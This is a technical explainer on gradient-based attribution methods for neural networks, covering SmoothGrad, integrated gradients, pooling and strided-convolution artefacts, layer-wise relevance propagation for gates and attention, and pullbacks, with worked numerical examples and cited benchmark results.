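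The swap fails if the score has a jump, as in the earlier model that gives 5 when a pixel is brighter than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The blurred version of that model slopes upwards around 0.5, but the gradient is zero at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns zero. The swap also fails if the software takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging.

SmoothGrad also does not solve saturation. In the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a noisy copy of the input has a non-zero slope only if the noise takes x below 1. If x ranges from 0 to 2, noise with a standard deviation of 10% of that range gives an average slope of about 0.0000003, and 20% gives about 0.006. Integrated gradients gives an average slope of ½ over the path from 0 to 2 because the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest.

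Across a whole image, the noise also adds up to a large change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and noise of 0.1 in each moves the image by a distance of about 39, whereas changing a single value from black to full brightness moves it by 1. Many copies also contain impossible values, since at a black pixel the noise makes about half of them darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the speckle left in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and puts the share of this extra noise at up to about 12.6%.

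*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) changes how integrated gradients divides credit among pixels. At each step of the path, the method divides the change in the score among the pixels, giving larger shares to those with steeper slopes. A temperature setting evens out the shares. Across eleven convolutional and transformer networks, the method's maps were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input as those from the next-best method.

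Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because at a very high temperature every pixel gets the same share and the map hardly changes whatever the input. On three tests that remove or reveal pixels in order of attribution, the new method's average lead was only 0.44%. SmoothGrad came last on both tests that reveal pixels, for all six networks compared. This counts against using it to find the pixels a score depends on, but the poor result is partly because SmoothGrad estimates the effect of small changes, and revealing whole regions of an image is a large one.

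### What gradient × input misses

Within one linear region, gradient × input adds up to the score minus that region's constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show where the constant comes from. In a ReLU network with biases b₁, b₂ and so on,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

Gradient × input keeps only the first sum, which equals the whole score if the network has no biases. In such a network, multiplying the image by any positive number multiplies the score by the same number and leaves every ReLU in the same state, so the gradient is constant from black to the image. Gradient × input therefore gives the same map as integrated gradients with a black baseline, provided the image isn't on a kink. The three-pixel network has no biases, and at (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) both methods give (0, −0.4, 1.8), which adds up to 1.4.

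The saturated example needs its biases to saturate. Written as a − ReLU(b − x), with a and b both equal to 1, it gives:

| x | Output | x · slope | Part from a | Part from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At x = 2, the entire output comes from the constant a. This accounting is exact, but it leaves out the effect of x. At x = 0 the ReLU cancelled a, and raising x switched the ReLU off. Integrated gradients credits x for that. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to credit the biases, because the result then doesn't depend on a choice of baseline.

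In a real network the missing part is substantial, and it varies with the image because the image determines which ReLUs are on. Wang and colleagues report that a model reduced to this bias part still classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing. Srinivas and Fleuret add that batch normalisation introduces implicit biases, which are often much larger than the explicit ones.

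In a convolutional layer, every bias acts at each position in the grid, so its contributions form a map. Srinivas and Fleuret's method, FullGrad, rescales these maps from all the layers and adds them to gradient × input. Because of the rescaling, completeness no longer holds exactly, and Wang and colleagues note that the practical version also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers. FullGrad is relevant to Fel's argument because it shows that a method can take the gradient back to the pixels and also use the network's structure. It uses information from every hidden layer, and one ordinary backward pass to the pixels supplies all the derivatives it needs.

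### Faults that a smooth model would keep

Saturation would remain even in a perfectly smooth model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives an example that corresponds to f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which is infinitely differentiable. The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient × input gives 0.034 there. The function has no ReLU and no explicit bias other than the constant 1. Gradient × input misses almost the entire rise because it is local, relying on the slope at a single point.

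Smoothness doesn't prevent erratic gradients either. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is infinitely differentiable and stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Averaging helps, since the slope of the blurred function at σ = 0.1 is almost exactly 1. With 50 noisy copies, though, SmoothGrad's estimate would typically be off by about 1, which is as large as the slope itself. A limit on how fast the gradient changes protects against such swings, but this is a much stronger condition than the continuous derivative in Fel's definition.

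A method can't escape locality without a cost. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no attribution map for piecewise linear models can both be complete and depend only on the linear formula at the input. A formula for D inputs contains D weights and a constant, and a map has room for only D numbers. They illustrate the conflict with a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0):

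| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The same formula applies at all three inputs, but integrated gradients ranks x₂ above x₁ at the first, ties them at the second, and ranks x₁ above x₂ at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. It should be expected, because integrated gradients measures how the score built up from the baseline. For the same reason, it is a bad way to predict the effect of a small change to the current input.

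The faults that do depend on kinks are narrower. An attribution map can change with the slope the software assigns at zero, and integrated gradients can flip between two almost identical inputs. In a smooth model, the flip would become a steep but continuous change.

Grad-CAM is also local, because its weights are slopes at a single image. If the layers after the one it uses saturate, those weights can vanish just as a pixel's gradient does. Grad-CAM could still reduce gradient shattering, because its backward pass skips the earlier layers, where shattering can build up.

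## How pooling layers pass gradients back

Suppose one window of a pooling layer holds the values 3.0, 2.9, 1 and 0. Maximum pooling outputs 3.0, and average pooling outputs 1.725. In the backward pass, the layer receives the derivative of the score with respect to the window's output and divides it among the four entries.

For maximum pooling, Simonyan and colleagues give the rule

∂S/∂xᵢ = ∂S/∂y if xᵢ is the largest value in the window, and 0 otherwise

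where y is the layer's output for the window. Average pooling gives each of the four entries ¼ · ∂S/∂y. The table shows the resulting shares, and what happens to them when the 2.9 rises to 3.1:

| Window | Output of maximum pooling | Shares of the gradient | Output of average pooling | Shares of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 2.9, 1, 0 | 3.0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.725 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 3.0, 3.1, 1, 0 | 3.1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.775 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

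The output of maximum pooling moves by only 0.1, but the whole gradient moves from one entry to another.

Maximum and average pooling both pass back the whole gradient, because the shares they give to the entries in a window add up to 1. Maximum pooling gives all of it to the largest entry, so an entry of 2.9 that was close to the maximum receives nothing, just like an entry of 0.

A small change to the 2.9 leaves the output at 3.0, so its gradient of zero is correct as a local slope. But the 2.9 determines how much the output depends on the 3.0. Deleting the 3.0 lowers the output only to 2.9, whereas in the window (3.0, 0, 0, 0) it would lower the output to 0. Maximum pooling has the same output and the same gradient for both windows, so gradient × input gives them the same attributions. Integrated gradients does too if its path scales all four values up from zero together, because the 3.0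 is then the largest at every step.

When entries tie exactly for the maximum, the software has to choose which one receives the gradient. The most common tie occurs when every ReLU before the window has a negative input, which makes all four entries zero. This tie should be harmless, because the ReLU behind whichever entry is chosen blocks the gradient.

### Fine patterns in the gradient

In 2-by-2 maximum pooling with non-overlapping windows, only one input entry in four can receive a gradient. Even if the same derivative arrives at every window, the gradient passed back is nonzero only at scattered entries. Average pooling would spread each window's derivative evenly over its four entries.

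Muzellec and colleagues measured this effect with a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies represent broad patches, and high frequencies represent changes from one pixel to the next. They averaged the strength of each frequency over all directions and fitted a straight line to the result. The steeper the line's downward slope, the less fine detail the gradient contains.

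One study traced the gradient of a ResNet50 backwards from the prediction. It found no strong artefacts in the last block of layers, where the backward pass begins. A checkerboard appeared once the gradient had crossed a layer that shrinks the feature maps, and the high frequencies grew stronger towards the input. An untrained ResNet50 behaved similarly, so the pattern comes mainly from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing maximum pooling with average pooling weakened the high frequencies but did not eliminate them.

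Two details weaken the case against maximum pooling in this network. Muzellec and colleagues report that the slope jumps at each pooling layer between blocks, but they warn in their appendix that slopes from different blocks are not comparable because the grids differ in size. Comparing the two versions of the network at the same layer gives better evidence. However, the swap also replaced strided convolutions, which skip positions as they move across the image, so this comparison shows the joint effect of both kinds of layer.

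The VGG16 results show the effect of pooling more clearly, since only pooling shrinks the feature maps in that network. Max pooling added high frequencies, and average pooling reduced them below the level found after convolutions.

They also varied the stride, which is the distance between one window and the next. Maximum pooling added less high-frequency content with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, while increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. With a stride of 1, each window still passes the whole gradient to its largest entry, but the windows overlap, so an entry that is not the largest in one window can be the largest in another. The artefacts therefore depend on how the windows cover the grid as well as on the rule that only the largest entry in each window receives the gradient.

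These measurements suggest that Grad-CAM has an advantage on ResNet50, because its backward pass stops before the gradient reaches any layer where the checkerboard appears.

### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, removes the fine patterns after the gradient has been computed. It applies a Fourier transform to the gradient with respect to the pixels, deletes every frequency above a cut-off and transforms the result back. Saliency, SmoothGrad or another gradient-based method then uses this filtered gradient instead of the ordinary one.

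In the extreme case, such a filter keeps only the lowest frequency, which is the average. Applied to the single window, it turns both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), the same shares as in average pooling. The result no longer jumps when a different entry becomes the largest, but it also no longer shows which entry was largest. FORGrad uses no information about where the pooling windows lie or which entries were close to the largest, so it smooths the map without describing the pooling layers any better.

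The best cut-off varies with the network and the attribution method, so Muzellec and colleagues tuned it for each combination. They tried values from 224, which leaves the gradient of a 224-pixel-wide image unfiltered, down to almost zero. They kept the value with the highest average score on 1,280 ImageNet images.

The score is insertion minus deletion. Deletion removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and tracks how quickly the predicted probability falls. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in the same order and tracks how quickly the probability rises. Muzellec and colleagues then used the same score to judge the filtered maps on 1,280 other images. With filtering, saliency's score on ResNet50 improved from 0.18 to 0.28.

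Using separate images guards against a cut-off that happens to suit the tuning images, but not against one that happens to suit the score. The unfiltered methods had no setting tuned to insertion and deletion, and tuning is unlikely to lower the score because the search includes the option of not filtering.

Results on measures not used for tuning are therefore more informative, and they were mixed. For most methods, the maps became more stable under small changes to the input, as we would expect from a blur. Scores on μFidelity hardly changed. It measures how well the attributions of random sets of pixels predict the drop in the model's score when those pixels are hidden. Muzellec and colleagues argue that μFidelity favours maps with fine detail, and they found that random maps with high frequencies scored better on it than random smooth ones. They also found that the best cut-off for insertion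 and deletion was not always the best for μFidelity.

Filtering helped less on a vision transformer, which has no maximum pooling. This fits their diagnosis of where the high frequencies come from.

### Checkerboards from strided convolutions

A network can produce a checkerboard without pooling. Many networks shrink their feature maps with a convolution of stride 2, whose filter moves two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a 16-by-16 image and a 2-by-2 filter whose weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row.

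With a stride of 2, the positions of this filter don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed outputs therefore repeats the filter's weights across the image. In every block of four pixels, three have a gradient of 1 and the other has a gradient of −1. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, and its gradient would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

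Larger filters overlap, but often unevenly. With a 3-by-3 filter and a stride of 2, a pixel is multiplied by one, two or four of the nine weights, depending on its position.

The backward pass of a convolution is a deconvolution, or transposed convolution, which some image-generating networks also use to enlarge a grid. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this operation as fragile at best because it easily produces artefacts, even with carefully chosen filter sizes.

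The checkerboard map in the 16-by-16 example accurately describes a model that treats neighbouring pixels differently. A convolution is linear, so its gradient holds for large changes as well as small ones. Brightening a pixel with a gradient of −1 lowers the sum by the same amount.

One response is to change the model. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) visualised the second layer of the network that had set the ImageNet record in 2012. They found aliasing, false patterns that arise when a grid samples an image too coarsely. They reduced the first layer's stride from 4 to 2 and its filter width from 11 pixels to 7. The new network had no visible aliasing in its second layer and classified images better.

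Herdt and colleagues wanted smoother maps for existing networks, and they compared three ways of getting them:

- Backward averaging leaves the network's predictions alone. At each strided convolution, it averages the gradient over four copies, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. In the 2-by-2 example, every pixel would get ½.
- Forward averaging runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs. The smoothed gradient then follows from the ordinary chain rule, but the predictions change.
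- A trained replacement swaps each strided convolution for two convolutions of stride 1 with a smooth shrinking step between them. Herdt and colleagues trained these new layers to reproduce the output of the old ones and kept the rest of the network fixed.

In all three cases, they left the first strided convolution unchanged and made maps of hidden layers after it. They tested these maps with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each activation with its value for a baseline input. The score changes below are averages over three ImageNet networks and their hidden layers. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

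| Version | Accuracy of ResNet34 | Accuracy of ResNet50 | Change in insertion | Change in deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.29% | 76.15% | – | – |
| Backward averaging | 73.29% | 76.15% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward averaging | 53.25% | 73.00% | −7.02% | +44.2% |
| Trained replacement | 73.12% | 76.05% | +2.14% | +11.8% |

Backward averaging leaves the predictions unchanged, but its backward rule comes from the layers of the forward-averaged network, which loses 20 percentage points of accuracy on ResNet34. The smoother map therefore uses gradients from layers that behave differently from the ones it is supposed to explain.

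The trained replacement keeps almost all of the accuracy, but similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients, as x + 0.01·sin(1000x) in the previous section shows. A map made from the replacement network explains that network and may not explain the original.

All three methods gave worse deletion scores. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make some positions matter more than others in the original network, so it relies on fewer of them, while the replacement relies on them more evenly. If so, part of the checkerboard reflects how the network works, and removing it makes the map less faithful.

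### Recording where the maximum was

Zeiler and Fergus made their visualisations with a deconvnet, a method that traces an activation deep inside a network back to the pixels that caused it. Maximum pooling makes this difficult, because an output of 3.0 could have come from any of the four entries in the window. The deconvnet therefore records the position of each maximum during the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. On the way back, the deconvnet places each value at the recorded position and fills the rest of the window with zeros.

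Simonyan and colleagues showed that routing a signal back with the switches is identical to the gradient's rule for maximum pooling. Any method that takes the gradient back through such a layer therefore already uses the structural information in the switches.

The deconvnet and the gradient differ only at the ReLUs. The gradient blocks a returning signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks negative returning signals regardless of that input.

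The three-pixel network shows how much the deconvnet depends on its switches. With average pooling, a signal of 2 returns to each of the two ReLUs. Both signals are positive, so the deconvnet passes both and gives the map (−2, 0, 2) for every image. With maximum pooling, the map for the image (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) is (0, −4, 4), because the larger value in the window came from the last two pixels. When the first two pixels produce the larger value, the map is (−4, 4, 0).

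*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about networks in general. Without pooling layers, according to the paper, the deconvnet shows average features instead of an explanation specific to the image. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) had also reported that the deconvnet did not always work well without max pooling. The paper proposed a variant, guided backpropagation, which blocks a signal if either the ReLU's input or the returning signal is negative.

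Switches make a deconvnet map specific to the image, but not necessarily to the network's decision. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one convolution, a ReLU and a final fully connected layer. Adding max pooling after the ReLU did not change how saliency maps behaved, but it made the deconvnet behave like guided backpropagation, which in their analysis does "nothing but image recovery". The deconvnet map can therefore partly copy the input image even though each switch correctly records which entry was largest.

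### Sharing in proportion to the activations

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give the near-winners a share. Their method passes back relevance instead of a derivative. Relevance is a portion of the score, and each layer divides what it receives among its inputs so that the total stays the same. If the output of a pooling window has relevance R, entry i gets

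Rᵢ = R · xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

The values 3.0, 2.9, 1 and 0 add up to 6.9, so their shares are about 0.43, 0.42, 0.14 and 0. When the 2.9 rises to 3.1, the shares become about 0.42, 0.44, 0.14 and 0, so a small change in the window now changes the explanation only slightly.

To derive this rule, Montavon and colleagues write maximum pooling as the sum of the entries multiplied by the ratio of the maximum to that sum. In the example, 3.0 = 6.9 × 0.435. The ratio stays the same if the entries swap places or all grow by the same factor, so they treat it as approximately constant. With a constant ratio, each entry contributes in proportion to its value.

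But the ratio can change a lot when a single entry changes. If we set the 3.0 to zero, the sum falls to 3.9, and a fixed ratio of 0.435 would give an output of 1.7. The actual output is 2.9, a ratio of 0.74.

The next table compares four ways of crediting the entries for the output of 3.0. The third row uses the economics method described in the previous section, which switches the entries on one at a time.

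| Method | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1 | 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Deleting one entry at a time | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Averaging over all orders | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Proportional sharing | 1.30 | 1.26 | 0.43 | 0 | 3.0 |

Proportional sharing comes close to the average over all orders here, partly by luck. The match also suggests that the rule reflects how easily the 2.9 could have replaced the 3.0 with little change to the maximum. For the window (3, 1, 1, 1), however, averaging over all orders credits the 3 with 2.25 and each 1 with 0.25, whereas proportional sharing gives 1.5 and 0.5. The proportional rule gives too much credit to small values, which affect the maximum only if every larger value is removed.

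The rule also requires non-negative entries, which a ReLU guarantees, and it fails when all of them are zero because it then divides by zero. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) add a tiny constant to prevent this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*.

Kim and colleagues use proportional sharing as an optional part of their method, RectGrad. At each ReLU, RectGrad passes the gradient back only where the activation multiplied by the gradient exceeds a threshold. This makes the maps rough, and Kim and colleagues present proportional sharing as a way to smooth them.

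They also apply the rule to gradients instead of relevance, which changes what the rule means. If an incoming gradient of 1 splits into 0.43, 0.42, 0.14 and 0 and we multiply each share by its entry, we get 1.30, 1.22, 0.14 and 0, which add up to 2.67, not 3.0. The result is neither the derivative of the pooling layer nor a complete division of its output.

One of their experiments partly tests whether the smoothing helps. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 after covering the top left corner of every training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, so a faithful map should give it almost no attribution. RectGrad with proportional sharing gave it the least of the methods they tested, but plain RectGrad did about as well, so the low attribution is probably due mostly to the threshold.

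Grad-CAM produces the same proportions as proportional sharing without any special rule. In VGG16, a maximum-pooling layer follows the last convolution, so Grad-CAM's short backward pass goes through it. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map to get that map's weight, w. This average depends on the total gradient each window receives, not on which entry receives it. Multiplying w by the activations gives 3.0w, 2.9w, w and 0 for the four entries.

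The 2.9 therefore gets almost full credit, as Fel's argument might lead us to expect from a method that uses a hidden layer. But this credit comes from the activations, not from how the layer pools them. If the layer averaged the activations instead of taking their maximum, Grad-CAM would split the credit within the window the same way, even though the 2.9 would then affect the output as strongly as the 3.0.

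## Gates that scale a signal

Gates are computed factors that scale another signal. Most are smooth, so the gradient exists and software computes it correctly. However, gradient × input tends to give too much credit when it turns slopes into shares of the score, whereas in maximum pooling the gradient can give an important value no credit.

Suppose a gate a = 3 multiplies a signal b = 2, giving an output of 6. (Gates in an LSTM stay between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is the same.) The gradient is 2 for a and 3 for b, so gradient × input gives each an attribution of 6. The attributions add up to 12, twice the output. For a product of three factors, they would add up to three times the output.

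Each attribution of 6 is correct on its own, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole output. But adding the two attributions counts the same 6 twice. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each factor 3.

In many networks, the gate and the signal come from the same input. The activation function SiLU multiplies x by a gate computed from x:

SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

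Its slope has two terms:

σ(x) + x · σ(x) · (1 − σ(x))

The first term is the effect of x as the signal, and the second is the effect of x on its own gate. Holding the gate fixed means treating σ(x) as a constant in the backward pass, which keeps only the first term.

| x | Output | Gradient × input | With the gate held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.24 |

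At x = −2, gradient × input has the wrong sign to be a share of the output. The gradient is correct, since raising x slightly from −2 lowers the output. If the gate is held fixed when taking the gradient, gradient × input always equals the output, because the output is x times the gate.

ReLU is a special case in which the gate is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A small change in the input doesn't change the gate except at zero, so the second term is zero and the two methods agree.

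### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Much of the work on gates uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. Like the proportional rule for maximum pooling, it passes back relevance instead of a derivative. In a layer of weighted sums, neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the next layer, zⱼ is that neuron's weighted sum including its bias, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Each neuron passes relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the sum, but the bias's share is not passed back.

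For the three-pixel network and the image (0.3, 0.2, 0.9), the relevance starts at 1.4, the network's score. All of it goes to the second ReLU because the first one outputs 0. The second ReLU's input is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the third pixel receives 1.4 · 0.9/0.7 = 1.8 and the second receives 1.4 · (−0.2)/0.7 = −0.4. Gradient × input gives the same map.

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the rule above equals gradient × input if we replace the slope of every activation function f with the ratio f(z)/z. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same. For SiLU, the ratio is σ(z), so LRP holds the gate fixed.

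The ratio becomes very large for inputs near zero when the activation function is not zero at zero. For example, the sigmoid σ outputs about 0.5 at z = 0.01, so the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with such functions.

Their proof does not cover networks that multiply two computed signals. They also show that DeepLIFT, which is designed to satisfy completeness, loses that property when a network contains products. LRP therefore needs a separate rule for gates.

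### Dividing a product in an LSTM

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, because it determines the product's size, and so how much relevance the product receives.

A later chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019), adds a mathematical argument based on the nearest point at which the product would be zero. Credit goes to whatever has to change to reach that point. A sigmoid gate can come close to zero but never reach it, so the signal has to change and therefore gets the credit. The argument is exact if the signal comes from a ReLU or has no activation function, but only approximate for the tanh that LSTMs normally use.

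The next table applies four rules to a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, whose product is −0.2:

| Rule | Gate | Signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| All to the signal | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Equal split | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| In proportion to the two values | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The proportional rule divides by the sum of the gate and the signal, which is only 0.1 here, so it produces large attributions with opposite signs that still add up to the correct total.

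In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared the rules on an LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and measured the change in accuracy. On their scale, removing random words scores 0, and removing the words that occlusion ranks highest scores 100.

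| Method | Most relevant words removed first | Least relevant words removed first |
|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| In proportion to the two values | 15 | 11 |
| Equal split | −3 | 3 |

The equal split did no better than chance, although its total is as correct as the signal rule's. One likely reason is that an LSTM multiplies its memory by a gate at every word, so an equal split halves the relevance flowing back through the memory each time. After ten words, less than 0.1% is left.

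Arras, Osman and colleagues also trained 50 tiny LSTMs to subtract one number in a sequence from another and ignore the rest. Each number's attribution should correlate perfectly with its value, at −100% for the number being subtracted and 100% for the other. Giving all the relevance to the signal produced correlations of −99.3% and 98.5%, while splitting it equally between the signal and the gate produced only −28.9% and 7.7%.

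Gradient × input also did well on this task, with 97.9% and −98.8%, possibly because the gates were saturated. When a gate is close to 0 or 1, its slope is close to zero, so gradient × input gives it little credit anyway.

### Attention and normalisation

These LSTM results are now mostly of historical interest, but transformers raise the same problem. In a transformer's attention layer, each position in the sequence, which stands for a word piece or an image patch, collects information from the others as a weighted sum:

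O = A · V, where A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d)

The rows of V, called values, hold the information that the layer passes on. The queries Q and keys K determine how much each position takes from every other position, and d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the resulting scores into positive attention weights A, which add up to 1 and act as gates on the values.

Transformers also normalise their vectors, dividing each one by a measure of its size. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and we want to explain the first output, 0.6. Gradient × input gives 0.384 to the 3 and −0.384 to the 4. These attributions sum to zero for every vector, because doubling both entries leaves the output unchanged. If we hold the divisor fixed at 5, the 3 receives the whole 0.6 and the 4 receives nothing.

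Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. In *XAI for Transformers*, they treated the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that fixing the attention weights is the same as the LSTM rule, which assigns all the relevance to the signal. The rule needs only one backward pass, in which the software stops the gradient at the gates.

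Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that this ignores how the model computed its attention weights. Their method splits the relevance of each product equally between the two factors, then passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. At the softmax it uses gradient × input, which leaves some relevance behind as a kind of bias because softmax gives every position a positive weight even when all its inputs are zero.

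An equal split, however, violates implementation invariance, because the result depends on how the program groups the factors, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. The three factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes (2 · 3) · 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 · (3 · 4). Integrated gradients gives each factor 8 in both cases.

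You et al. then compared fixed attention with AttnLRP on BERT, a language model from 2018, using two collections of film reviews. They measured how well the attributions correlated with the effect of masking one word at a time. They also removed words in order of attribution and measured the gap between removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant first. Higher scores are better in every row.

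| Test | Fixed attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| SST, correlation with masking | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| SST, gap in removal test | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| IMDB, correlation with masking | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| IMDB, gap in removal test | 6.75 | 6.36 |

Fixed attention has a clear lead only in the first row. You et al. suspect that the softmax step in AttnLRP is the problem. When several positions have large but similar inputs to the softmax, the gradients there are a poor guide to the effect of removing one of them. Fixing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers.

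Recent methods combine the two approaches. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, splits relevance equally between the factors of products such as Q · Kᵀ and A · V, but holds normalisation and sigmoid gates fixed. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts LRP to Mamba, a family of sequence models that rely heavily on gates. It holds the gate inside SiLU fixed, but splits relevance equally where the model multiplies two separately computed signals.

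These rules do not yet cover the whole transformer. *Revisiting LRP* points out that they ignore positional encoding, which gives the model each word's position, and that relevance gets lost as a result.

### Uses in language models

The choice of rule can matter greatly in current language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding the attention heads and other components that a model relies on for a task. On addition, gradient × input scored 0.14, AttnLRP 1.19 and integrated gradients 1.20, where higher is better. Gradient × input also scored 0.14 on three other arithmetic tasks, where AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.09.

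On tasks about matching verbs to their subjects, the methods performed almost equally well. On ARC, a set of school science questions, gradient × input did better, scoring 1.18 to 0.99. Gradient × input is therefore a poor choice for some tasks, but not for language models in general. The comparison also doesn't isolate how much of the failure on arithmetic is due to gates, because AttnLRP changes the backward rule for several kinds of layer at once.

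Researchers have started using these attributions for more than explanation. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends AttnLRP's product rule to the model's weights and uses the results to guide fine-tuning. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules while a model is running.

### Pullbacks

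Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, apply the idea of fixed gates to the whole network. Leaving biases aside, they write the network as

f(x) = W(x) · x

This resembles the formula for one region of a ReLU network, but here W(x) can change smoothly with the image. W(x) contains the values of all the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors for that image. The pullback for a class is that class's row of W(x). Multiplying this row by the input gives exactly the class's score. Gradient × input generally does not give this score, because the gradient also includes the effect of x on W.

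The formula alone does not determine the pullback. For the product x₁x₂, the row could be (x₂, 0) or (0, x₁), and both give the right output. The choice depends on which factor we regard as the gate, and that has to come from the architecture. For attention, Satkiewicz and colleagues send everything through the values, as Ali and colleagues did.

In a network with only ReLU and maximum pooling, the pullback equals the gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore soften these layers in the backward pass and leave the forward pass unchanged. At a ReLU with input z, they multiply the returning signal by

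Φ(z/τ)

instead of by 0 or 1. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ is a temperature that they set to 0.6. If small changes to the image moved z randomly with a standard deviation of τ, Φ(z/τ) would be the probability that the ReLU is on. The method therefore resembles SmoothGrad but needs no noisy copies. On ten images with ResNet50, it took 0.10 seconds and SmoothGrad took 2.6.

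At a maximum-pooling window, entry i receives the share

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ)

with τ = 0.3. For the window (3.0, 2.9, 1, 0), the shares are about 0.58, 0.42, 0.001 and 0. When the 2.9 rises to 3.1, the first two shares swap places. Like proportional sharing, this rule gives the near-winner credit, but it gives almost nothing to the 1.

Softening the pullback removes its exact match with the score, which was the main argument for the pullback. In the three-pixel network at (0.3, 0.2, 0.9), the gradient is (0, −2, 2) and the softened pullback is (−0.87, −0.89, 1.76). Multiplied by the input, the softened pullback adds up to 1.14, but the score is 1.4. The temperature suits networks with batch normalisation, whose ReLU inputs are typically larger than the ones here. Satkiewicz and colleagues used the softened version in their tests on convolutional networks, so the exact match doesn't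 hold there either.

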